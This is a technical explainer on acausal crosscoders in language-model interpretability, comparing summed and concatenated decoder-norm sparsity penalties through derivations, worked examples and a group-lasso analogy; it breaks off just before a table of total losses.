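# Summed and concatenated decoder-norm penalties in acausal crosscoders

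## What is an acausal crosscoder, and why is its penalty weighted by decoder norms?

An acausal crosscoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those states into parts that people may be able to interpret. It works on several layers of the larger network at once, whereas most earlier tools of this kind worked on one at a time. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic dated 25 October 2024. They call the note preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results shown at a lab meeting.

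A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct the larger network's states accurately while using only a few of its parts at a time. A penalty discourages it from using more parts, and the size of the penalty depends on how large certain learned vectors, the decoder vectors, are. When the crosscoder covers several layers, there is more than one reasonable way to measure how large they are.

### Activations, features and the sparse autoencoder

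A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called an activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. At any layer, it equals the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers up to that point have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). So whatever layer 3 adds is still present at layer 10, unless something in between cancels it.

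Single coordinates of these vectors seldom have a clear meaning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) sets out the working hypothesis that a network represents concepts as directions in the activation space, and that it fits in more directions than the space has dimensions by making them almost perpendicular to one another. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents.

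A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions from a large sample of activations at one layer. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each index $i$ stands for one latent, a learned unit of the dictionary. The encoder weights $w_i$ and bias $b_i$ determine its activation $f_i(x)$, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Its decoder vector $d_i$ is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction, and $b^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant offset.

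Many papers also call latents "features", which can be misleading because a latent may not match anything the network represents. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) built synthetic data with known features and found that some dictionaries had near-zero reconstruction error even though their latents matched none of those features.

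The basic training loss adds two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which here is the sum of all activations because none of them is negative. The penalty coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

Researchers want a small L0, which is the number of latents active on a token, averaged over many tokens. They penalize L1 instead because L0 changes only in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't minimize it directly. A common measure of reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations around their mean. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary that always outputs the mean. Templeton and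 colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the fraction of variance unexplained was at most 0.35.

Raising $\lambda$ buys sparsity at the price of accuracy. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) give figures for a dictionary of 131,072 latents on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer:

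| Penalty coefficient λ | L0 | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 |

L1 is an imperfect stand-in for L0, though, because it penalizes the strength of an activation as well as its presence. It therefore pulls activations below the values that would reconstruct best, an effect called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example in which a single latent $f$ has to reproduce the value 1, with $\lambda = 1$. The loss $(1 - f)^2 + f$ is smallest at $f = 1/2$, although $f = 1$ would reconstruct the value perfectly. L0 can also change substantially while L1 barely moves. Anthropic's team had cases in which training twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and L1 by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. A result about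 L1 therefore does not necessarily hold for L0.

### The rescaling loophole

The loss above has a worse defect than shrinkage. It penalizes $f_i$, but the reconstruction depends only on the product $f_i d_i$. If we halve a latent's encoder weights and bias, its activation halves on every token, because scaling ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. If we also double the latent's decoder vector, the reconstruction is unchanged. L0 is unchanged too, because the same latents are active on the same tokens. But the latent's penalty has halved, and we can repeat the rescaling to reduce it further.

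The table follows one latent through this manoeuvre with $\lambda = 1$. The decoder norm is the Euclidean length of the decoder vector.

| Activation | Decoder norm | Length of the vector added to the reconstruction | Penalty on the activation alone | Penalty on activation × decoder norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.08 | 100 | 8 | 0.08 | 8 |

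Training can push the values in the fourth column towards zero without making anything sparser, which Templeton and colleagues call "cheating" the L1 penalty. The penalty in the last column prevents this by multiplying each activation by the decoder norm. Shrinking the activation and increasing the norm to match then leaves the penalty unchanged, so training can lower it only by making latents contribute less or switching them off.

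Researchers first closed the loophole differently. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, its 2023 study of a one-layer model, Anthropic held every decoder vector at length one throughout training, which rules out the stretching. In April 2024 its team dropped this constraint and put the norm into the loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) named this the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty because its value is the same for all rescaled versions of the same dictionary.

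Weighting the penalty by decoder norms and fixing those norms at one are mathematically equivalent. A dictionary trained with the weighted penalty can be converted into one with unit-norm decoder vectors by dividing each decoder vector by its norm and multiplying the corresponding encoder parameters by the same norm. Anthropic's team does this after training to simplify its analysis code. The converted dictionary makes identical predictions, and its plain L1 penalty equals the original's weighted penalty. Any advantage must therefore come from how gradient descent behaves when the norms can vary.

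There is some evidence for such an advantage. Anthropic's team believed this change was the most important it had made since 2023, though it had made several at once and had not tested each separately. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that, with the original penalty, their gated autoencoders (a variant that decides separately whether a latent is active and how strongly) trained well only if they periodically reinitialised "dead" latents, those that had stopped activating. With the weighted penalty, they could skip this step. The weighted penalty did not prevent dead latents at every scale, however. Templeton and colleagues also used it, and about 2% of the latents in their smallest dictionary and 65% in their largest were dead at the end of training.

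The plain L1 autoencoder now serves mainly as a baseline, as Barez and colleagues note, but decoder-norm weighting is still used. The training recipe for autoencoders and crosscoders in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) replaces L1 with a penalty that levels off for strong activations, and it still multiplies each activation by its decoder norm inside that penalty.

### From one layer to many

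An autoencoder covers one layer, and training a separate one for each layer of a model produces repetitive dictionaries. When one layer adds a feature to the residual stream and later layers carry it along, the feature shows up again in each of those layers' dictionaries.

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical stretch of five layers. Features 1 and 2 are present in all five, and the model combines them into feature 3, which is present from the third layer on. Separate autoencoders would need thirteen latents: five each for features 1 and 2, and three for feature 3. In a diagram of how these latents influence one another, most arrows would run from a feature to its own copy in a later layer. An ideal joint dictionary would need three latents. One could try to group the copies afterwards by how similarly they activate, but Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult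 because what each autoencoder learns is partly random.

Their second reason is that a model may build one feature across two neighbouring layers that work roughly in parallel, each supplying part of it. They call this cross-layer superposition, and an autoencoder confined to one layer is poorly suited to finding such a feature.

A crosscoder gives each latent one encoder vector and one decoder vector per layer, but only one activation per token. With $a^l$ for the activation vector at layer $l$:

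$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l w_i^l \cdot a^l + b_i\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^l = b^{l} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^l$$

Suppose a latent in a two-layer crosscoder has bias −1. If the first layer's encoder contributes 3 on some token and the second's contributes 2, the latent's activation is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. If its decoder vectors have lengths 1 and 0.5, it adds a vector of length 4 to the first layer's reconstruction and one of length 2 to the second's. The list of its decoder norms, here (1, 0.5), is its decoder profile. The two decoder vectors may point in different directions. An earlier method by Yun and colleagues fitted one dictionary to all layers and counted a feature as the same only if its direction stayed the same, whereas a crosscoder identifies a feature across layers by its activating on the same tokens.

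In an acausal crosscoder, every latent can read from and write to all the chosen layers, regardless of their order, so activations at the last layer can help reconstruct those at the first. In the causal variants, a latent can write only to layers at or after the one it reads from, which matches the direction in which information flows through the studied network.

The full loss has the same two parts as before:

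$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \|a^l - \hat{a}^l\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, s_i$$

where $s_i$ stands for the size of latent $i$'s decoder. Lindsey and colleagues rescale each layer's activations before training, so that all layers count for about the same in the first term. The layers need not belong to one model, either. The same equations hold if $l$ runs over the corresponding layers of two models, and researchers use crosscoders in this way to find out what has changed between a model and its retrained version.

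There are now two ways to count active latents. Global L0 counts each active latent once, however many layers it writes to. The latent-layer count includes each active latent once for every layer it writes to, averaged over tokens. In the five-layer example, on a token where all three features are present, separate autoencoders have thirteen active latents between them. The ideal crosscoder has a global L0 of 3, but its latent-layer count is still 13, since its latents write to five, five and three layers. Global L0 should be low if one wants a short description of the whole model, while the latent-layer count should be low if one wants a short description of each layer by itself. Decoder norms rarely reach exactly zero in training, so the latent-layer count also needs a cut-off below which a latent is treated as not writing to a layer.

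### What is the norm of several decoder vectors?

The rescaling loophole remains in a crosscoder. Halving the latent's activation from 4 to 2 and doubling its decoder norms from (1, 0.5) to (2, 1) leaves both reconstructions unchanged. Fixing every decoder vector at length one would close the loophole, but every latent would then have to write equally strongly to every layer, so no latent could be specific to one layer. The penalty therefore has to include the decoder's size. But each latent now has one decoder vector per layer, so "the decoder norm" is no longer a single number.

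One candidate is the sum of the per-layer decoder norms. The other is the norm of the single vector formed by joining all the layers' decoder vectors end to end. For the latent above, the sum is 1.5 and the concatenated norm is about 1.12, so at an activation of 4 and $\lambda = 1$ the summed-norm penalty is 6 and the concatenated-norm penalty is about 4.5. The loophole argument gives no reason to prefer either measure, because it requires only that the measured size double when all the decoder vectors double, which is true of both.

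Tang and colleagues treat a crosscoder as an autoencoder whose input and target are the layers' activations joined into one vector. This matches the equations, since the squared errors summed over layers equal the squared error of the joined vector, and the encoder's sum over layers is a single dot product with the joined activations. Neither the encoder nor the reconstruction error depends on where one layer ends and the next begins, so the boundaries between layers can affect training only through $s_i$.

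In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues treat the choice between summing the decoder norms and taking the norm of the concatenated decoder vectors as a key decision in crosscoder design. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that concatenating the vectors "might seem like the natural thing to do", but they used the sum in every experiment in their note.

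## How do the summed and concatenated penalties treat the layers of one latent?

Take a single latent in a crosscoder over $L$ layers, with decoder vector $d^l$ at layer $l$, and write $n_l = \|d^l\|$ for its decoder norm there. The two candidate measures of its size are

$$S = \sum_{l=1}^{L} n_l, \qquad J = \sqrt{\sum_{l=1}^{L} n_l^2}.$$

$J$ is the norm of the joined vector, because the squared length of that vector is the sum of its squared coordinates across all layers. On a token where the latent has activation $f$, the summed-norm penalty is $\lambda f S$ and the concatenated-norm penalty is $\lambda f J$. Lindsey and colleagues call $S$ the L1 norm of the per-layer norms and $J$ their L2 norm. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) calls the corresponding penalties "block-sum" and "joint".

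Both penalties use the norms of a latent's decoder vectors but not their directions, so a latent whose decoder direction changes from layer to layer has the same penalty as one with the same norms and a constant direction.

### How far apart the two measures can be

For any decoder profile over $L$ layers,

$$J \le S \le \sqrt{L}\, J.$$

The left-hand inequality follows from squaring the sum:

$$S^2 = J^2 + 2\sum_{l<m} n_l n_m.$$

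None of the products is negative, so $S$ is at least $J$. The two are equal only when every product is zero, which means that the latent writes to at most one layer. For the right-hand inequality, expand the squared differences between layers:

$$L J^2 - S^2 = \sum_{l<m} (n_l - n_m)^2 \ge 0.$$

A latent confined to one layer has the same penalty under both measures. The summed penalty $S$ is at most $\sqrt{L}$ times the concatenated penalty, and it reaches that limit only when the latent's decoder norms are the same at every layer. In the 18-layer crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained, the maximum factor would be about 4.2.

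The squared ratio $(S/J)^2$ works as an effective number of layers. If a latent has the same norm $n$ at $k$ layers and zero elsewhere, then $S = kn$ and $J = \sqrt{k}\,n$, so the squared ratio is exactly $k$. For uneven profiles it falls in between:

| Decoder profile | $S$ | $J$ | $(S/J)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| (3, 1, 0.2) | 4.2 | 3.17 | 1.76 |
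| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1.73 | 3 |

The third profile has three nonzero entries, but one is much larger than the others, so the profile counts as fewer than two layers. Unlike the latent-layer count, this number doesn't require a cut-off below which norms are treated as zero.

Changing the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ cannot turn one penalty into the other, because the ratio between them differs from latent to latent. Raising $\lambda$ under $J$ multiplies every latent's penalty by the same factor, while switching from $J$ to $S$ raises the penalty by the largest factor for the latents spread most evenly across layers.

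### One long autoencoder, or several that share their activations

Apart from its penalty, a crosscoder is an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the layers' activations stacked into one vector. That autoencoder's penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the stacked decoder vector, which is $J$, so a crosscoder that uses $J$ in its penalty is the same as the autoencoder. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows this in an appendix for a crosscoder over two models, a base model and the chat model trained from it. The same argument works for any number of layers, so whatever holds for the single-layer autoencoder, including shrinkage, also holds for a crosscoder with the concatenated-norm penalty.

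The loss under $J$ therefore stays the same when a rotation mixes the layers. If the stacked activations are rotated so that each new coordinate combines numbers from several layers, and the encoder and decoder vectors are rotated in the same way, the latent's activations, the size of the reconstruction error and $J$ do not change, but $S$ generally does. For example, with two layers that are each one number wide, a latent with decoder profile (1, 0) has $J = S = 1$. A 45-degree rotation turns the profile into (0.71, 0.71), which leaves $J$ at 1 and raises $S$ to 1.41. Training with $J$ can still produce a layer-specific latent if the feature is confined to one layer, but the penalty itself does not favor such latents.

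The summed-norm penalty allows a different regrouping. Summing over latents first and layers second, the whole loss becomes

$$\sum_l \Big( \|a^l - \hat{a}^l\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, n_{i,l} \Big),$$

where $n_{i,l}$ is the decoder norm of latent $i$ at layer $l$. Each bracket is the loss of a single-layer autoencoder, and the brackets are tied together only because all the layers use the same activations $f_i$. Lindsey and colleagues designed their loss this way so that they could compare its value with the total loss of separately trained autoencoders at the same penalty coefficient.

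### The pull on each layer

Gradient descent moves the decoder vectors against the gradient of the loss, so the gradients of $S$ and $J$ give the force with which each penalty shortens the vector at each layer. For a layer with nonzero norm they are

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial d^l} = \frac{d^l}{n_l}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial d^l} = \frac{d^l}{J},$$

both multiplied by $\lambda f$ in the loss. Each points along the decoder vector itself, so the penalty shortens the vector without turning it. The lengths of these gradients differ. Under $S$ the length is 1 at every nonzero layer, however weak. Under $J$ it is $n_l/J$, the layer's share of the joined length. For the profile (3, 1, 0.2), the pulls under $S$ are 1, 1 and 1, and under $J$ they are about 0.95, 0.32 and 0.06.

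If nothing opposed the penalty and the norms shrank at these speeds, the weakest layer's norm would reach zero under $S$ after 0.2 units of time, the middle one after 1 and the strongest after 3. Under $J$, the three norms would keep their ratio of 15 to 5 to 1 and reach zero together after about 3.17 units.

In training, the reconstruction error opposes the penalty, so whether a layer's norm stays at zero depends on how the penalty grows near zero. There, $S$ grows in proportion to the layer's norm, while $J$ grows with its square. For example, increasing the third layer's norm from 0 to 0.2, next to norms of 3 and 1, raises $S$ by 0.2 but $J$ by only 0.006. Under $S$, a layer therefore stays at exactly zero unless writing to it improves the reconstruction faster than a fixed rate. Under $J$, any first-order improvement is enough to make the norm nonzero, provided the latent is in use at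 some other layer.

Minder and colleagues plot both functions for two decoder norms, with arrows showing the negative gradients. They conclude that the sum drives one of the two norms towards zero much more quickly than the concatenation does. They describe this as an inductive bias of the crosscoder, meaning a tendency that comes from the training objective rather than the data.

### The optimum for one isolated latent

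For a single latent, the point where the penalty and the reconstruction error balance can be calculated exactly, assuming that the latent's activations $f(x)$ and the rest of the dictionary stay fixed and that training finds the exact minimum of squared error plus penalty.

Let $r^l(x)$ be the part of layer $l$'s activation vector that remains after subtracting the constant offset and the contributions of all other latents. The latent has to reproduce this remainder as $f(x)\, d^l$. Without a penalty, the best decoder vector is the least-squares solution

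$$c^l = \frac{E[f\, r^l]}{E[f^2]},$$

where $E$ is the average over tokens. If the remainder consists of $f(x)$ times some fixed vector, plus noise uncorrelated with $f$, then $c^l$ is that fixed vector. Its length $c_l$ is what "true strength at layer $l$" means here. Completing the square gives

$$E\|r^l - f d^l\|^2 = \text{constant} + E[f^2]\, \|d^l - c^l\|^2.$$

Add the average penalty $\lambda E[f]\, s$, where $s$ is $S$ or $J$, and divide everything by $E[f^2]$. The quantity to minimise is then

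$$\sum_l \|d^l - c^l\|^2 + 2t\,s, \qquad t = \frac{\lambda E[f]}{2E[f^2]}.$$

With $s = S$, this splits into a separate problem for each layer. The best $d^l$ points along $c^l$, because every other vector of the same length lies further from $c^l$. Only the length remains to be chosen, by minimising $(n_l - c_l)^2 + 2t\,n_l$. The derivative is zero at $n_l = c_l - t$. If that value is negative, the best available length is zero:

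$$n_l = \max(c_l - t,\ 0).$$

With $s = J$, there is a single problem of the same form, for the joined vector. Its best length is $\|c\| - t$, where $\|c\| = \sqrt{\sum_l c_l^2}$, and its direction is that of the joined vector of true strengths. Every layer therefore shrinks by the same factor:

$$n_l = \max\!\Big(1 - \frac{t}{\|c\|},\ 0\Big)\, c_l.$$

For true strengths (3, 1, 0.2) and $t = 0.5$, $\|c\|$ is about 3.17 and the factor is about 0.84.

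| Layer | True strength | Norm under $S$ | Norm under $J$ | Lost under $S$ | Lost under $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.53 | 17% | 16% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 50% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.17 | 100% | 16% |

The first layer is almost the same under both penalties, but the weaker layers differ. $S$ removes the third layer entirely, although the feature is present there. Minder and colleagues call the corresponding failure in two-model crosscoders Complete Shrinkage. $S$ also raises the ratio between the first two layers from its true value of 3:1 to 5:1. $J$ preserves the shape of the profile, so the effective number of layers stays at 1.76, whereas under $S$ it drops to 1.38.

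The third layer stays nonzero under $J$ even when the coefficient is raised to match the shrinkage under $S$. At the same coefficient, $S$ causes more shrinkage here, with a squared distance between learned and true vectors of 0.54, compared with 0.25 under $J$. Raising the coefficient under $J$ until its distance is also 0.54 gives norms of about (2.30, 0.77, 0.15). No coefficient removes the third layer before the others, because $J$ sets either all the layers to zero or none of them.

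If the latent takes the same value $a$ whenever it is active, the threshold is $t = \lambda/(2a)$, which does not depend on how often the latent is active. A layer then survives under $S$ if $a\,c_l$, the length of the vector that the latent should contribute there, is more than $\lambda/2$. When activations vary, $E[f^2]/E[f]$, an average that gives more weight to strong activations, replaces $a$.

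Under the same formulas, the two penalties also differ on features that are weak at every layer. If a feature has a true strength of 0.4 at each of four layers, and $t = 0.5$ again, every layer is below the threshold, so $S$ removes the latent completely. The joined strength is 0.8, which is above the threshold, so $J$ keeps the latent with a norm of 0.15 at each layer. This difference matters for cross-layer superposition, where several layers each supply part of a feature, which was one of the original motives for crosscoders. If the parts are small, the summed-norm penalty can eliminate a latent that would be worth having for all the layers together.

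How far these results carry over to a trained crosscoder depends on the three assumptions. Fixing the overall scale of the activations is harmless, because the loss depends only on the product of activation and decoder vector. Fixing their pattern is a restriction, because the encoder can learn to activate the latent on different tokens as the decoder changes. The encoder is also not penalized, so a latent may keep reading from a layer it no longer writes to. Fixing the rest of the dictionary prevents another latent from taking over this latent's contribution at a layer where it is weak, which can lead latents to merge or split. Gradient descent moves in finite steps, so it tends to leave a norm fluctuating near zero where the formula gives exactly zero.

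### The effect of layer scale

The rule for $S$ compares each $c_l$ with the same threshold, so its result depends on the units of each layer's activations. If we multiply the third layer's activations by ten, and divide the encoder weights that read from it by ten to keep $f$ the same, the true strengths become (3, 1, 2) and $S$ gives (2.5, 0.5, 1.5). In the old units the third norm is now 0.15 instead of zero, so the latent survives at the third layer even though only the units have changed. In general, multiplying a layer's activations by $k$ changes its threshold in the old units from $t$ to $t/k$.

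$J$ also depends on the units, but less. After the same change, the common factor rises from 0.84 to 0.87, and the third norm is still 0.17 in the old units. A layer with very large activations would dominate both $\|c\|$ and the reconstruction error, but no layer's norm would switch between zero and nonzero independently of the others.

Besides balancing the reconstruction errors, normalising each layer before training therefore makes the layers' thresholds comparable under $S$. Delisle and Tan, who train crosscoders on pairs of activation vectors, divide the activations by their root-mean-square norm and apply both penalties in the rescaled units. For the outputs, they use either one scale for both vectors or a separate scale for each. A single scale preserves any difference in size between the two.

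Giving each layer its own scale equalises the layers' overall size, but not necessarily the strengths of their features. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, Delisle and Tan measured how much of each layer's variance lies along its dominant direction. The share was about 10% at layer 0, 93% at layer 3 and 45% at layer 10. They trace such dominance to massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. After normalisation, all the other directions together account for only 7% of the variance at layer 3, compared with 90% at layer 0. A feature that accounts for the same fraction of this remainder at both layers would have a true strength about 3.5 times smaller at layer 3. Under $S$ it could fall below the threshold there and stay above it at layer 0. This is an inference from their variance shares, not a result they report, but it suggests that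 dividing by a layer's overall size may not be enough to equalise the features.

Two-model crosscoders have the same problem. Minder and colleagues observe larger activation norms in the chat model than in the base model, which shifts the whole distribution of relative decoder norms, including those of shared latents, towards the chat model.

Normalising the error alone can make matters worse. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes crosscoders over a panel of four language models and gives a version of the loss with the summed-norm penalty. The error term divides each model's squared error by that model's variance, giving the fraction of variance unexplained, but the penalty uses the decoder norms without rescaling them. Unless one also rescales the activations, this reverses the earlier bias. In the three-layer example, with every layer's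 variance equal to 1 at the start, multiplying the third layer by ten multiplies its variance by 100. Dividing its error by 100 then raises its threshold from 0.5 to 50 in the new units, or 5 in the old ones, so even a feature with a true strength of 3 would vanish at that layer. The main experiments in *Reference Feature Atlases* use BatchTopK, a training rule that keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring activations in each batch, instead of the penalty. One reason the paper gives is that feature counts are more stable under BatchTopK when the models' activation scales differ.

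### Both penalties as a group lasso

Statisticians faced the same choice in regression well before crosscoders. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, consider explanatory variables that come in groups. A categorical variable such as a person's region is a typical group, because it enters the regression as several yes-or-no columns. The analyst wants to know whether region matters, so the method should keep or drop all of these columns together. The lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients, selects columns one at a time and often keeps more variables than necessary. Yuan and Lin instead study the group lasso, which Bakin proposed in 1999 and which penalises the sum of the Euclidean norms of the groups' coefficient vectors.

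When the columns within each group are orthonormal, meaning perpendicular and of length one, their solution for group $j$ is

$$\beta_j = \Big(1 - \frac{\lambda\sqrt{p_j}}{\|z_j\|}\Big)_{+} z_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the number of coefficients in the group, $z_j$ is the least-squares fit to whatever the other groups leave unexplained, and the subscript $+$ replaces negative values by zero. Apart from the constant $\sqrt{p_j}$, this is the rule derived above for both penalties. If the group is one latent's decoder vector at one layer, it gives $c_l - t$, the result for $S$. If the group is the latent's decoder vectors at all layers, it gives the common factor of $J$.

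| Penalty on a latent's decoder | Group | What becomes zero together |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute coordinates (lasso) | One coordinate | One coordinate |
| $S$ | One latent at one layer | The latent's whole vector at that layer |
| $J$ | One latent at all layers | The latent everywhere |

Yuan and Lin draw the surfaces on which such penalties are constant for a case with three coefficients. The lasso's surface has corners on all the axes, and solutions tend to land on corners, where some coefficients are exactly zero. The plain Euclidean norm's surface is a sphere, which has no corners and so does not encourage zeros. Within a single latent, $J$ is a plain Euclidean norm. It produces sparsity only between latents, because the loss adds up the $J$ values of different latents.

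Their objection to the lasso also explains why the first row of the table is unnecessary here. The lasso solution changes when the same group is described by a different set of orthonormal columns. In a crosscoder, the corresponding choice is the set of coordinates for a layer's activation space, and single coordinates seldom have a clear meaning. Rotations within a layer change neither $S$ nor $J$, but rotations that mix layers can change $S$. $S$ therefore depends on layer boundaries, which seems easier to defend than depending on coordinates, since the layers are real divisions in the network.

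The constant $\sqrt{p_j}$ makes the penalty heavier for larger groups. Layers of one model usually have the same width, so including the constant would only rescale $\lambda$. In a crosscoder over models of different widths, it would increase the penalty on wider models relative to narrower ones. Lindsey and colleagues do not include it in their summed norm.

The analogy is limited because a regression's columns are given, whereas a crosscoder learns its activations along with its decoder. Yuan and Lin's conditions for the optimum therefore apply to the decoder only while the activations stay fixed, and the weight on each group, $\lambda E[f]$, changes as the encoder learns. Still, the grouping makes clear which count each penalty relaxes. Lindsey and colleagues describe the summed version as relaxing sparsity over pairs of a feature and a layer, which corresponds to the latent-layer count.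 By the same reasoning, the concatenated version relaxes global L0.

### Shared and private dimensions in multi-view learning

*Factorized Latent Spaces with Structured Sparsity* (Jia, Salzmann and Darrell, 2010) describes a computer vision model that is closer to the crosscoder. Its data consists of several "views" of the same thing, such as features of a photograph and the three-dimensional pose of the person in it. The model is meant to separate the information the views share from the information private to each. Each view has its own dictionary, and a single set of weights per example reconstructs all the views. This is the decoder of an acausal crosscoder if we replace views with layers and weights with latent activations.

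Their penalty treats each latent dimension's dictionary vector in each view as a separate group, as $S$ does, so that a view can drop the dimensions it doesn't need. In its basic form, the method also limits the size of the weights. Without that limit, optimization could keep lowering the penalty by shrinking the dictionary vectors and enlarging the weights to compensate, which is the rescaling loophole in reverse. Unlike $S$, the penalty measures each vector by its largest absolute entry instead of its Euclidean length, because earlier work had found this more effective.

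In a test on artificial data with a known answer, each of two 20-dimensional views contained a signal shared by both and a private signal, along with random noise and a weak disturbance common to both views. The full method recovered the three signals, and each view's dictionary had a vector of zeros for the other view's private signal. Canonical correlation analysis, a standard way of finding what two data sets have in common, recovered the shared signal but also picked up the common disturbance. On human pose data with three views, some dimensions were used by all three views and others by only the two views made of image features. The crosscoder counterpart of the second kind would be a latent that writes to some of the layers and has zero decoder norm at the rest.

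These results show that grouping by view can find private dimensions, but the penalty on the dictionaries did not produce them alone. Jia and colleagues point out that this penalty does not guarantee sharing, because a large enough dictionary can hold the same information in several places. They therefore replaced the limit on the weights with a second penalty that pushes whole latent dimensions out of use, which favours storing shared information only once. The summed-norm crosscoder has no separate term of this kind, and a calculation for one isolated latent cannot show whether it needs one.

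## Which penalty favours one shared latent over several layer-specific ones?

The summed-norm penalty encourages sharing if its total is lower for a dictionary with one shared latent than for an equally accurate dictionary with several layer-specific ones. Suppose a feature fires on the same tokens at $L$ layers, with activation $a$ and a strength of 1 at each layer. A single shared latent with a decoder norm of 1 at every layer reconstructs it perfectly, as do $L$ layer-specific latents, one for each layer.

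| Dictionary | Penalty under $S$ | Penalty under $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | $\lambda a L$ | $\lambda a \sqrt{L}$ |
| $L$ layer-specific latents | $\lambda a L$ | $\lambda a L$ |

The two dictionaries have the same penalty under $S$, but under $J$ the shared latent's penalty is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{L}$, a reduction of 29% for two layers, 55% for five and 76% for eighteen. In the five-layer example that Lindsey and colleagues use to motivate crosscoders, three features occupy five, five and three layers. With unit strengths and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty under $S$ is 13 whether the dictionary has thirteen separate latents or three shared ones. Under $J$, sharing lowers it from 13 to about 6.2.

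The tie under $S$ does not depend on equal strengths. On any token, the summed penalty (leaving out $\lambda$) is

$$\sum_i f_i S_i = \sum_l \sum_i \|f_i\, d_i^l\|,$$

the total length of all the vectors that latents add to the layers' reconstructions. It makes no difference which latent adds which vector. Cutting a latent into layer-specific pieces with the same activation therefore leaves the penalty unchanged, whatever the latent's decoder profile and directions. Under $J$ the same cut raises the penalty from $fJ$ to $fS$. For the profile (3, 1, 0.2), that is an increase from 3.17 to 4.2 per unit of activation, or about a third.

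Replacing $L$ layer-specific latents with one shared latent reduces $J$ by less than it reduces global L0, which drops from $L$ to 1, and leaves the latent-layer count unchanged. $J$ penalises dividing the layers between latents that fire together, rather than the number of latents as such. Two latents that always fire together, each with profile (0.5, 0.5), receive the same total penalty under $J$ as one with profile (1, 1).

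### When the feature is sometimes missing at one layer

Features seldom match this well across layers. Suppose a feature is present at layer 2 on only 80% of the tokens on which it is present at layer 1, with an activation and a strength of 1 wherever it occurs. Three dictionaries could represent it:

- **Separate:** one latent for each layer.
- **Shared plus remainder:** one latent that writes to both layers on the 80%, and a layer-1 latent for the other 20%.
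- **Merged:** one latent that is active on all these tokens, with decoder norms of 1 and 0.8.

The figures below are averages over the tokens on which the feature is present at layer 1, with $\lambda = 1$ for the penalties.

| Dictionary | Global L0 | Latent-layer count | Penalty under $S$ | Penalty under $J$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Shared plus remainder | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.33 | 0 |
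| Merged | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.28 | 0.16 |

The merged latent always contributes 0.8 at layer 2, which is 0.2 too small on 80% of the tokens and 0.8 too large on the rest. Its average squared error is therefore $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$.

Under $S$, all three dictionaries have the same penalty, so they differ only in error. The merged latent is worse by 0.16 for every $\lambda$, and the other two dictionaries tie. Under $J$, the shared-plus-remainder dictionary and the separate one both reconstruct perfectly, but the shared-plus-remainder dictionary has a lower penalty, so it is better for every positive $\lambda$. The merged latent has the lowest penalty, so it should be the best of the three when $\lambda$ is large enough. With the norms in the table, that would happen above a $\lambda$ of about 3.2.

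Training would not hold the norms at those values, however. The formulas for one isolated latent apply exactly to all three dictionaries, since no two latents here ever write to the same layer on the same token. Using them to shrink each decoder to its best length gives these total losses:

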